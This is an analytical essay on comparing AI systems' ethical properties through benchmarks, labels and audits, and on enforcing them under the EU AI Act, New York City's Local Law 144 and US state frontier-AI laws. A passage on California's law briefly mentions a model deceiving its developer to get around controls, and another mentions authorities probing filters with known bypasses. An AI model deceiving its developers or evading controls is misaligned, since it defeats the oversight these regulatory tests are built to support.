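Suppose an employer is choosing between two screening tools and wants to know which treats candidates more fairly. One vendor reports a gap of one percentage point between the error rates for women and men, and the other reports a gap of two. The smaller gap is evidence of a fairer tool only if the two figures are comparable.

### What makes results comparable

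Results are comparable if they describe the same property and come from the same test, run under the same conditions, on versions that the employer can buy. A mismatch in any of these can create a difference that the tools themselves didn't cause. For example, one vendor may have compared rejection rates among qualified candidates while the other compared selection rates among all candidates, or one may have tested engineers' CVs and the other nurses'. The effect of the chat format in Chen and Xiao's experiment showed that conditions can matter just as much.

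Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) compares eight companies' models on a Stanford safety benchmark. It identifies versions in detail, giving release dates for several models, such as 7 August 2025 for GPT-5, and the numerical precision at which some of the others ran.

Companies' descriptions of how careful they have been are much harder to compare, because they have no common scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes in prose how hard companies tried to bring out their models' full capabilities in safety tests. One entry describes flexible compute limits in hacking tests and results after five attempts per question in other tests. If another company instead gave its model better tools or fine-tuned it, readers couldn't tell from the descriptions which company had tried harder.

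Adding numbers to a comparison does not necessarily improve it. If one vendor consulted 200 candidates and another consulted 20, the second may still be the only one that changed its design in response.

### COMPL-AI: from the AI Act to benchmarks

COMPL-AI is an attempt to compare language models on properties that the AI Act calls for. Guldimann and colleagues started with six ethical principles in the Act's preamble and collected the Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They restated these as 18 technical requirements, in terms AI researchers already use, and looked for existing benchmarks to measure each one. For example, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI became the requirement "disclosure of AI presence". Its test has 74 yes-or-no questions, some deliberately misleading, to which the model must reply that it is not human.

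| Principle | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None that applies to a model on its own |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, resistance to cyberattack | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitability of training data, copyright, user privacy | None |
| Transparency | Capabilities, interpretability, disclosure of AI presence, traceability | Explainability, general description, summaries of risks and of evaluations |
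| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias, absence of discrimination | None |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content | Environmental impact |

Benchmarks could measure 12 of the 18 requirements, and forms or summaries cover another four. The remaining two could not be measured because corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, had no clear technical definition, and explainability had no adequate measurement tool. Some of the measured requirements are narrower than their names suggest. "Traceability" means that software can detect a watermark in the model's text, and the tests of "interpretability" measure only how well calibrated the model's confidence is.

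Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, nine of them with downloadable weights, on up to 23 benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1. They took simple averages at each level, reasoning that the Act does not rank its requirements. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Overall | Robustness and safety | Transparency | Fairness and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
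| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Yi 34B | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

No model scored above 0.63 on the absence of discrimination. Capable models could also do badly on other properties, as Mixtral did, scoring 0.68 on capabilities but only 0.32 on resistance to cyberattack. Yi 34B correctly denied being human in only 36% of the disclosure questions, while Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B always did.

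Some scores reflect the benchmark's design more than the models' properties. Every model scored 1 on user privacy because the test could not detect memorised personal information without the training data. They all scored 0 on traceability because none had a built-in watermark.

GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Claude 3 Opus is also doubtful. For the closed models, the researchers copied some scores from developers' reports and could not run some benchmarks. Claude has no score for interpretability, so its transparency average covers three requirements instead of four, including a zero for traceability. If Claude had matched GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98 on interpretability, its transparency score would have been 0.72 and its overall score 0.84, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's.

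### Why the scores are not compliance

Guldimann and colleagues write that nobody can judge compliance from the scores until standards specify what compliance requires. The Act asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, and no standard establishes whether 0.83 is appropriate. The suite also tests only the model, whereas many of the Act's duties apply to the whole system. It has only a few benchmarks for each requirement. Guldimann and colleagues still concluded that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because the developers disclosed too little about training, which benchmarks don't measure. They intended the suite to help developers assess their own models, not to rank models.

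More benchmarks of the same kind would not fill every gap. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the Act's taxonomy of risks from general-purpose models and found a "profound misalignment". Established benchmarks were not designed to measure the large-scale risks that the Act's rules for these models focus on.

COMPL-AI has since become a public leaderboard. LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports results for two small DeepSeek models, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Alibaba's Qwen. They ranked lowest on the leaderboard for cybersecurity. They also showed more bias than the models they were built on, but produced less toxic text. Comparing each model with the one it was built on is useful because both took the same tests and differ mainly in DeepSeek's additional training.

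The documentation for the second version of *COMPL-AI*, a benchmark suite from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, warns against directly comparing scores between the first and second versions, even on the same benchmark. One reason is that models now write out their answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas the first version used the probabilities they gave to the options. The second version also replaces benchmarks that have become too easy. If one vendor quotes a score from the first version and another quotes one from the second, the difference may come entirely from the changes to the suite.

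### When a lead is too small to count

Even a fair comparison may not establish which system is better. Suppose tool A makes the right decision on 90% of 1,000 applications, and tool B on 92% of another 1,000. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013.

The two-point lead is about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally accurate tools would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time, so this result does not establish which tool is more accurate. With about 1,600 applications for each tool, the same lead would just have reached the usual 95% confidence level.

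Testing both tools on the same applications can make the comparison more precise. The comparison then depends only on the applications where one tool is right and the other is wrong. Suppose the tools disagree on 60 of 1,000 applications, with B right on 40 and A right on 20. B still leads by 20 correct decisions, but the standard error is now √60, or about 7.7 decisions, so the lead is 2.6 standard errors. The precision improves because the tools make many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 164 applications, and the lead would again be only 1.6 standard errors.

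Long rankings make small differences look more meaningful than they are. If 12 tools were all 90% accurate and each was tested on a separate set of 1,000 items, the best would on average score about three percentage points higher than the worst by chance. Chance produces larger differences on shorter tests. On COMPL-AI's 74 disclosure questions, only two answers separate Claude 3 Opus at 1.00 from GPT-4 Turbo at 0.97, but Yi 34B's score of 0.36 is far too low for chance to explain.

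### How weights decide the winner

When systems differ on several properties, which one ranks higher can depend on how much weight each property gets. Suppose system A scores 0.9 on robustness and 0.5 on transparency, while system B scores 0.6 on robustness and 0.7 on transparency.

| Weights (robustness / transparency) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.675 |

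System A ranks above system B only if robustness has a weight above 0.4. Publishing this break-even weight would be more useful than publishing a winner, because readers could compare it with the weight they would give robustness themselves. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In COMPL-AI, GPT-4 Turbo scored at least as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo on every requirement, so no choice of weights would rank it lower.

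The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of weights. If the transparency scores come from ranked levels, like those of IEEE 7001, the distances between the scores are arbitrary. Scoring B's level 0.9 instead of 0.7 would not change the transparency ranking, but it would raise B's average with equal weights to 0.75, above A's.

Even equal weighting requires a judgment about what to weight equally, and that judgment can change the ranking. In COMPL-AI, Yi 34B scores higher than Mixtral (0.75 to 0.74) when each principle counts equally, but lower (0.68 to 0.69) when each requirement does.

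*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models. The dashboard is based on COMPL-AI and combines four scores into a "Trust Factor" out of 100.

| | Weight | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to cyberattack | 35% | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Toxicity (higher is better) | 25% | 0.596 | 0.750 |
| Privacy | 20% | 0.728 | 0.728 |
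| Robustness | 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trust Factor | | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| Result with equal weights | | 70.6 | 71.3 |

Equal weights would reverse the order. The privacy and robustness scores cannot distinguish between the models. The privacy check scanned a set of invented documents rather than the model, and the robustness score came from a simpler substitute for the benchmark, which gave every model a perfect score. Together they add 34.6 points to every model's Trust Factor. Quériaux and colleagues treat the Trust Factor as a guide to the detailed results rather than a verdict, and the dashboard marks the substitute check, but someone who looked only at the total would not know this.

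An average can also hide which categories account for a model's lead. On the Stanford benchmark, GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90. GPT-5's lead came entirely from system and operational risks, where it scored 0.98 and Claude scored 0.81. Claude scored higher on content safety, with 0.88 to GPT-5's 0.83, and was equal or slightly ahead in the other two categories. A buyer worried mainly about harmful content would have had reason to prefer Claude despite its lower average.

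### Labels modelled on energy labels

A grade from A to G is a familiar way to present such results. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) published a proposal for an AI label based on the VCIO model and inspired by energy labels. VDE (2022) also cites the labels on household appliances as the model for its specification. Hauschke and Hildebrandt wrote the specification as a possible basis for an "AI Trust Label". This label grades transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability separately and has no overall grade, so a buyer can see when one product is better on privacy and another on transparency.

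The AI label is less like an energy label than it looks, because a refrigerator's grade depends on how much electricity it uses in a standard test, while many of the AI label's grades depend on what the company does. For example, one reliability indicator gives an A for "continuous" monitoring and testing across all intended conditions of use, a C for "regular" monitoring and testing of important areas, and a D if they are only "occasional". Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a quarterly test is regular or occasional, and none of these grades measures how often the product fails.

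Other rules make the grades harder to compare. Assessors can skip certain indicators that do not apply, so two products may get the same grade on different evidence. An A on a "positive anchor" indicator gives the whole criterion an A, even if the product did poorly on other indicators, unless a negative anchor has already failed the criterion. Martin and colleagues argue that indicators must change with how a system is used. This makes the indicators more relevant, but a B for a rescue robot and a B for a face-swapping app may have little in common.

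Newer schemes keep the graded approach. Casadomo (2024) reports that IEEE, VDE and Positive AI published a joint specification that grades systems on six principles instead of passing or failing them. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced MISSION KI, a voluntary standard for AI below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, MISSION KI also uses VCIO, but providers first describe how the system is used and analyse how much protection that use needs. The screening tool is high-risk, so MISSION KI does not cover it.

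Another weakness of voluntary labels is that an AI vendor expecting an E can decline to be graded. Buyers would then see mostly good grades and could not easily tell whether an unlabelled tool would have earned a B or a G. EU law avoids this problem for appliances by requiring energy labels on poor ones as well as good ones.

Letter grades also exaggerate some differences and hide others. In EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), which uses preliminary data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A with 81 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 with 79 and GPT-5.4 Mini with 74 both get a B. Opus shares a grade with a model five points below it, even though it is only two points behind Sonnet. The certificate shows the separate scores beside the letter, so a careful reader can notice this.

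### How people read labels

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 people prototype labels for two image-recognition models. The labels resembled energy labels and gave each model's energy use, accuracy, speed, robustness and compound grade. Participants liked how quickly they could compare models, and one said it was like shopping for a washing machine.

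Participants also misread parts of the label. One thought robustness meant that the model rarely hallucinates, when it meant resistance to altered inputs. Others could not tell how the compound grade was determined or what a green rating meant for them. Only one of the 16 was a beginner with AI, so the general public might well have more trouble. The study used interviews, which cannot show whether labels lead people to choose better models.

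The properties shown on a label can change what people care about. After seeing the labels, participants said energy use was important as often as they said accuracy was, and they seemed more concerned about resources than in the earlier discussion. A hiring label that showed accuracy and speed but left out error rates by group could therefore draw attention away from discrimination.

Fischer and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether labels increase people's trust in AI, with one study finding an increase and another finding no such effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used one of the two words. "Trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios, but it did make them see the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, although no test of the car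 had measured benevolence. A label that names the measured property, such as "error gap below 3 points", is less likely to suggest qualities that nobody has verified.

Detailed results also need good presentation. Quériaux and colleagues asked ten people factual questions about an evaluation, first using the raw files and then using a dashboard that a bank had built for compliance staff. Participants answered 27 of 60 questions correctly with the raw files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. The improvement may partly reflect practice, because everyone used the raw files first, and nine of the ten participants were AI researchers rather than compliance staff. The dashboard also made it harder to count the benchmarks in the evaluation, because it grouped them by requirement. Only three people counted correctly with the dashboard, compared with seven using the raw files. A reader who miscounts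 may not realise that a score rests on a single benchmark.

### Minimum levels or averages

Averaging across properties has the same drawback as averaging across criteria in the VCIO label, because a good score can make up for a bad one. This is reasonable for speed and energy use, which a buyer can trade against each other. It is much harder to defend for discrimination, because candidates whom a tool wrongly rejects gain nothing from its clear disclosure notice. Requiring a minimum score on each property prevents this. If the minimum were 0.6 in the earlier example, A would fail on transparency despite its higher average with equal weights, and B would pass.

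Minimum levels also prevent a buyer from mistaking the best available system for a good one, since a ranking puts a system first even when none is adequate. Mitchell (2026), in *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says*, reports that the non-profit Aithos tested 12 models in ten scenarios based on the AI Act and the GDPR, and that all 12 models failed core checks.

Minimum levels give a vendor no reason to improve beyond the limit, and a tool just below the limit fails even if it is almost as good as one that passes. Requiring many minimums can also reject good tools by chance. If a tool meets ten limits and has a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using larger tests or by setting minimums only for properties where failure is unacceptable.

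An employer comparing the screening tools could first exclude any tool without evidence that it meets the limits for error rates, disclosure and robustness. It could then compare the remaining tools' separate scores, with their margins of error, and apply its own weights. If small changes in the weights change the result, the employer can reasonably choose the cheaper tool.

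## Enforcing ethics requirements with verified properties

An employer can replace a screening tool if it dislikes the tool's error rates, but candidates have to rely on someone who can make the vendor or the employer fix the problem. For a measured gap in error rates to lead to a sanction, there must be a legal duty, a test that shows a breach, an authority that runs the test or demands its results, and a penalty.

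| Link | In the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A law limits the gap to three points | The law asks only for "appropriate" fairness, or companies can decide that it does not apply to them |
| Test | An assessor measures the gap on several thousand applications | The sample is too small to prove a breach, or the test measures something else |
| Authority | A public agency orders the test or checks the vendor's own | The agency lacks staff or skill, or never hears about the problem |
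| Penalty | The vendor pays a fine or has to withdraw the tool | Paying costs less than fixing the tool |

A test that would justify refusing a certificate may be too weak to justify a fine. In the earlier example, the tool rejected 20% of 2,000 qualified men and 25% of 2,000 qualified women. The 95% interval for this five-point gap runs from about 2.4 to 7.6 points. A certifier with a three-point limit would refuse the certificate, because the vendor has not shown that the gap is small enough. But an authority that has to prove a breach could not do so with this result, because the true gap could be 2.5 points. If the rates stayed the same, the authority would need to test about 3,340 qualified people of each sex to rule out a gap of three points or less.

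### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to the screening tool from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The requirements cover both system properties and processes.

| Article | Main requirement | What an assessor would examine |
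|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life, with tests against thresholds fixed beforehand | Mostly the provider's process |
| 10 | Suitable data, which the provider has examined for bias | The data, and how the provider handled them |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Documents |
| 12 | Automatic logs | The system |
| 13 | Operation transparent enough for users to interpret the output, with instructions that state accuracy and known limits | The system and its instructions |
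| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system and stop it | The system, and the people who oversee it |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system |

None of these articles limits the gap in error rates between women and men. Article 10 requires the provider to check the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take suitable measures against them. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. An employer might therefore learn of a five-point gap from the instructions even though no one has broken these rules, but the employer could still be liable under discrimination law.

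Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, so an authority can check a specific figure as well as judge whether the accuracy is "appropriate". Suppose a provider states that its tool makes the right decision on 90% of applications, and an authority's test on similar applications finds 84%, with a margin of error of two points. The authority can then show that the instructions are wrong without settling what level of accuracy is appropriate. However, a cautious provider can avoid such a finding by stating a low figure.

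Measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires data on candidates' ethnicity, which EU data protection law usually forbids companies to process. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The EU's 2026 amendment extended this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI, where the processing is strictly necessary. An employer can now check its own results for ethnic bias with less legal risk, which strengthens the test link.

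The amendment also narrowed the duty for some products. An AI system counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems intended only for convenience or efficiency no longer count. This exempts many harmless systems from the high-risk rules, but it makes the scope of the duty depend partly on how a company describes its product.

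### A ban that an authority can test

One new prohibition depends on how a system behaves. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that the provider intended for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

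An authority can test whether the outcome is reproducible without knowing the provider's motives. It can try a range of requests, including known ways around the filters, on different days and record how often the system produces a banned image. The safeguards are harder to judge. According to the amendment's preamble, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If the system produces a banned image in one of 500 attempts, the authority and the provider may accept that figure but disagree about whether it is low enough.

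Some of these tests could be criminal, because a test that gets a system to generate child sexual abuse material creates that material. The preamble says the ban should not prevent evaluators from testing for compliance where national law gives them a defence. Legislators who regulate how a system behaves may therefore also have to make it lawful to test for that behaviour.

### Market surveillance and penalties

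Each EU country appoints *market surveillance authorities*, which check products already on sale. Under Article 74, they can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and the provider's training and test data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. If an authority finds that a system poses a risk and breaks the rules, it can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. Under Article 82, it can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

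An authority also has to find out that something is wrong. Anyone can submit a complaint, and employers will have to tell candidates when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. But a candidate cannot detect a gap in error rates from one rejection, so authorities that rely on complaints will hear more about missing notices than about unequal error rates.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines:

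| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Failing to meet the duties for high-risk systems, or the disclosure duties in Article 50 | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A screening-tool vendor with 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €1.2 million for a tool that isn't accurate enough. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for the same fault. The authority can also order either vendor to take the tool off the market, which could cost the smaller one far more than the fine.

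### The first harmonised standard covers management

An authority that wants to fine a vendor because its tool's robustness is not "appropriate" needs some agreed level to compare it with. Harmonised standards are supposed to help provide one. A system that meets them is presumed to conform only to the requirements they cover, as the European Commission notes in its request for the standards. An authority can rebut this presumption with evidence that the system falls short.

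The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the original April 2025 deadline and an extended August 2025 deadline, according to *AI Act*, a timeline of the law by the European Parliament's research service.

The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. It sets out how a provider should establish, run and maintain its quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as especially useful for demonstrating conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have such a system. In October 2026 the other standards for high-risk AI, including those on accuracy and robustness,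 were still in development.

A vendor can therefore follow a harmonised standard for managing its work, but there isn't one yet for how its tool behaves. This seems to contradict the idea that system properties are easier to verify, since one might then expect their standards to have come first.

But a standard can be easy to write for reasons that have little to do with verification. A quality management standard can apply to both a hiring tool and a medical scanner because it requires both providers to assign responsibilities, control changes and keep records. Experts can also draw on decades of experience with ISO 9001 when they write it. A robustness standard is harder to write because the two systems face different kinds of input and do different kinds of harm, so a single failure limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The experts also have to agree on test methods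 that keep changing. Once they agree on a limit and a method, an outsider can check a tool against them in weeks.

The order in which the standards appeared is therefore evidence that system properties are harder to specify for a whole market, but not much evidence about how hard they are to verify afterwards. The difference may not matter much for enforcement in the short run, because an authority cannot enforce a limit that nobody has set. If the standards on properties are still missing in December 2027, authorities will probably find it easier to penalise a vendor for a missing procedure than for a fragile tool.

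General-purpose models have even less support, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It refers developers to a code of practice, which can help them comply but gives no presumption of conformity.

### Who decides what the standards require

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their standards will strongly influence what the Act requires in practice. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The organisation argued that the Commission had not done enough to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable.

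The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. Her published questions included whether the Commission had the in-house expertise to review the content of AI standards, and whether it might replace deficient ones with its own "common specifications". *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness, and suggested ways to do so. She made this request public two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman,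 2026).

Openness matters most when a standards body sets a threshold or decides not to. The draft ISO standard on robustness lets companies choose their own thresholds. If a European standard did the same, a vendor could get the presumption of conformity with a limit that suits its product. There may be good technical reasons for such a choice, but candidates' representatives can challenge those reasons only if they know who made the choice and why.

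### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers tools very similar to the one in the running example. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer's three main duties are to have an independent auditor audit the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day.

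The auditor calculates how often the tool selects candidates of each sex, race and ethnicity, and then the impact ratios between groups. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median.

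Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women. Half of each group scores 45. The other men score 95, and the other women score 55. The median is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the ratio is a perfect 1. But an employer that interviews everyone above 80 would invite 50 men and no women.

The city had earlier proposed comparing average scores, which would have exposed this problem, since the men average 70 and the women 50. But averages can miss other cases. If every man scores 50 and the women are split evenly between 30 and 70, the averages are equal, yet a cut-off of 60 selects only women. A better test would compare the groups at the employer's actual cut-off or at several possible ones.

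The rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out. If the tool selects women and men at equal rates, but recruiters contact the highest scorers first and fill the posts before they reach most of the women, an audit of the tool's selections would find no disparity. The audit must normally use historical data, which in some circumstances may come from other employers that use the same tool. An employer's results could then look acceptable even if the tool works badly for its own candidates.

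In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also report difficulties with the law's data requirements, the groups it covers and its use of impact ratios. They work for a company that audits AI and built software to automate these audits, so they know the practical problems well but also have a commercial interest in how cities write such laws.

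Local Law 144 requires employers to measure and publish a tool's impact ratio but sets no minimum, so it can't be used to enforce the property itself. The tool from the earlier example, with an impact ratio of 0.60, would fall far short of the four-fifths rule of thumb, but an employer could post the result, notify candidates and keep using the tool without violating this law.

Publication might still pressure employers. Candidates could apply elsewhere, and lawyers could use a poor ratio as evidence in a discrimination case. But these risks also give an employer with a poor ratio a reason not to publish it, especially if it expects nobody to check.

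### How many employers complied

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early check in which 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, because the city's rules define such tools narrowly. According to DLA Piper, a tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can conclude that its tool is not covered because its recruiters consider the score alongside other criteria. An outsider who finds no audit report on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt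 or ignoring the law.

The law makes a measurable property depend on how much weight recruiters give a score, and only the employer can say how much that is. A law that covered every tool that scores or ranks candidates would be much easier to enforce, although it would also cover some tools that hardly affect decisions.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) concluded from 16 interviews that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

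### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had looked at the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations.

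Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The Comptroller did not retest the tools, so these violations are little evidence of whether any tool discriminated. The count may also understate the problem across the city, because the agency had chosen companies already known to have published an audit.

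A requirement that is easy to verify can still go unenforced if the authority checks it carelessly. Anyone can read a published audit and check whether it includes the required ratios, but the agency missed most of what the Comptroller found, mainly because it didn't use the resources it had. According to DLA Piper, it neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

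Complaints did not make up for this. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such failures add up. Suppose one complaint in four reaches the agency, and the agency recognises one violation in 17. A complaint about a real violation then has about a 1.5% chance of leading to a finding:

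1/4 × 1/17 ≈ 0.015.

Even for a whole year of maximum fines, $1,500 × 365 or $547,500, an employer's expected penalty would be only about $8,000. The two rates come from different exercises, and the agency might investigate a complaint more carefully than it reviewed the published audits. But routing every call correctly would quadruple the chance of a finding, so it would raise the expected penalty much more than doubling the maximum fine would.

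The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The accepted changes include routing complaints better, monitoring whether employers repeat their audits each year, consulting the technology office, and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. The agency declined to research why it received so few complaints, to look proactively for violations, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found.

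WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes an agency that has since gained larger budgets, more staff and a new division for research and analytics. It also describes a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More analysts could make the agency much better at checking published audits, but the audits would still have no pass mark.

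### The state laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The screening tool's vendor is far too small to be covered by these laws, but the company whose language model it uses may be covered. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law.

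| Law | Takes effect | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

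The central duty is mainly a process requirement: the company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces the most serious risks. Readers can easily check whether the framework exists, but it is harder to check whether the company follows it. California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about complying with their own frameworks, so a published promise can become a legal commitment.

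These laws address system behaviour in two places. The California law requires developers to explain in a framework how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. If a company commits itself to a numerical limit in a named test, an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test, which isn't possible if the company promises only to "evaluate risks rigorously". The law lets the company choose how specific its commitments are, and the company can later revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

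Incident reporting can also provide evidence of how a system behaves in real use, which is often better evidence than a test. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes some cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. But the developer has to notice the deception before it can report it, so a developer with poor monitoring may have fewer incidents to report than one with good monitoring.

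The audits in Illinois add an outside auditor. If the auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, the result is evidence about the company's conduct. It is also evidence about the model only if the framework contains a testable commitment and the auditor repeats the test instead of reading the company's results. The auditor's access also matters, because selected documents may not show that the company ran a test five times and reported the best result.

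Beginning with procedures makes sense because nobody has agreed on safe limits for most dangerous capabilities, and a fixed test could be obsolete within months. Coglianese and Lazer's argument for management-based rules fits these companies well, because they know far more about their models than any state agency does. But the penalties are small for companies of this size. The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with the AI Act's maximum of 3% for breaches of the high-risk rules.

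### Could measurable duties crowd out the others?

If a regulator can fine a vendor for a gap in error rates but can't prove that it ignored the people it consulted, the vendor has a reason to spend its money on the error rates. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when someone has several tasks that compete for time, and only some of them can be measured, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. In some cases, weak incentives or none are better than strong ones for only part of the job.

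For example, suppose the vendor's compliance staff have 100 days. Consulting candidates properly takes 40 days and reducing the gap takes 60, so they can do both. A new limit on robustness then requires another 40 days of work. If the vendor can be fined for missing that limit but not for holding a token consultation, it will probably reduce the consultation to a form on a website. Its tool will score better on everything the authority measures, but candidates will no longer have a say in how it works.

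Something similar can happen among measurable properties. Local Law 144 requires results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can comply without examining how its tool treats older or disabled candidates. Those groups are harder to study, partly because employers seldom know who belongs to them.

If nobody could prove that a vendor's consultation was a sham, the legal duty to consult had little force even before the limit on error rates existed, so the limit mostly displaces voluntary effort. That loss matters, but removing the limit to prevent it would harm the candidates who were wrongly rejected as a result.

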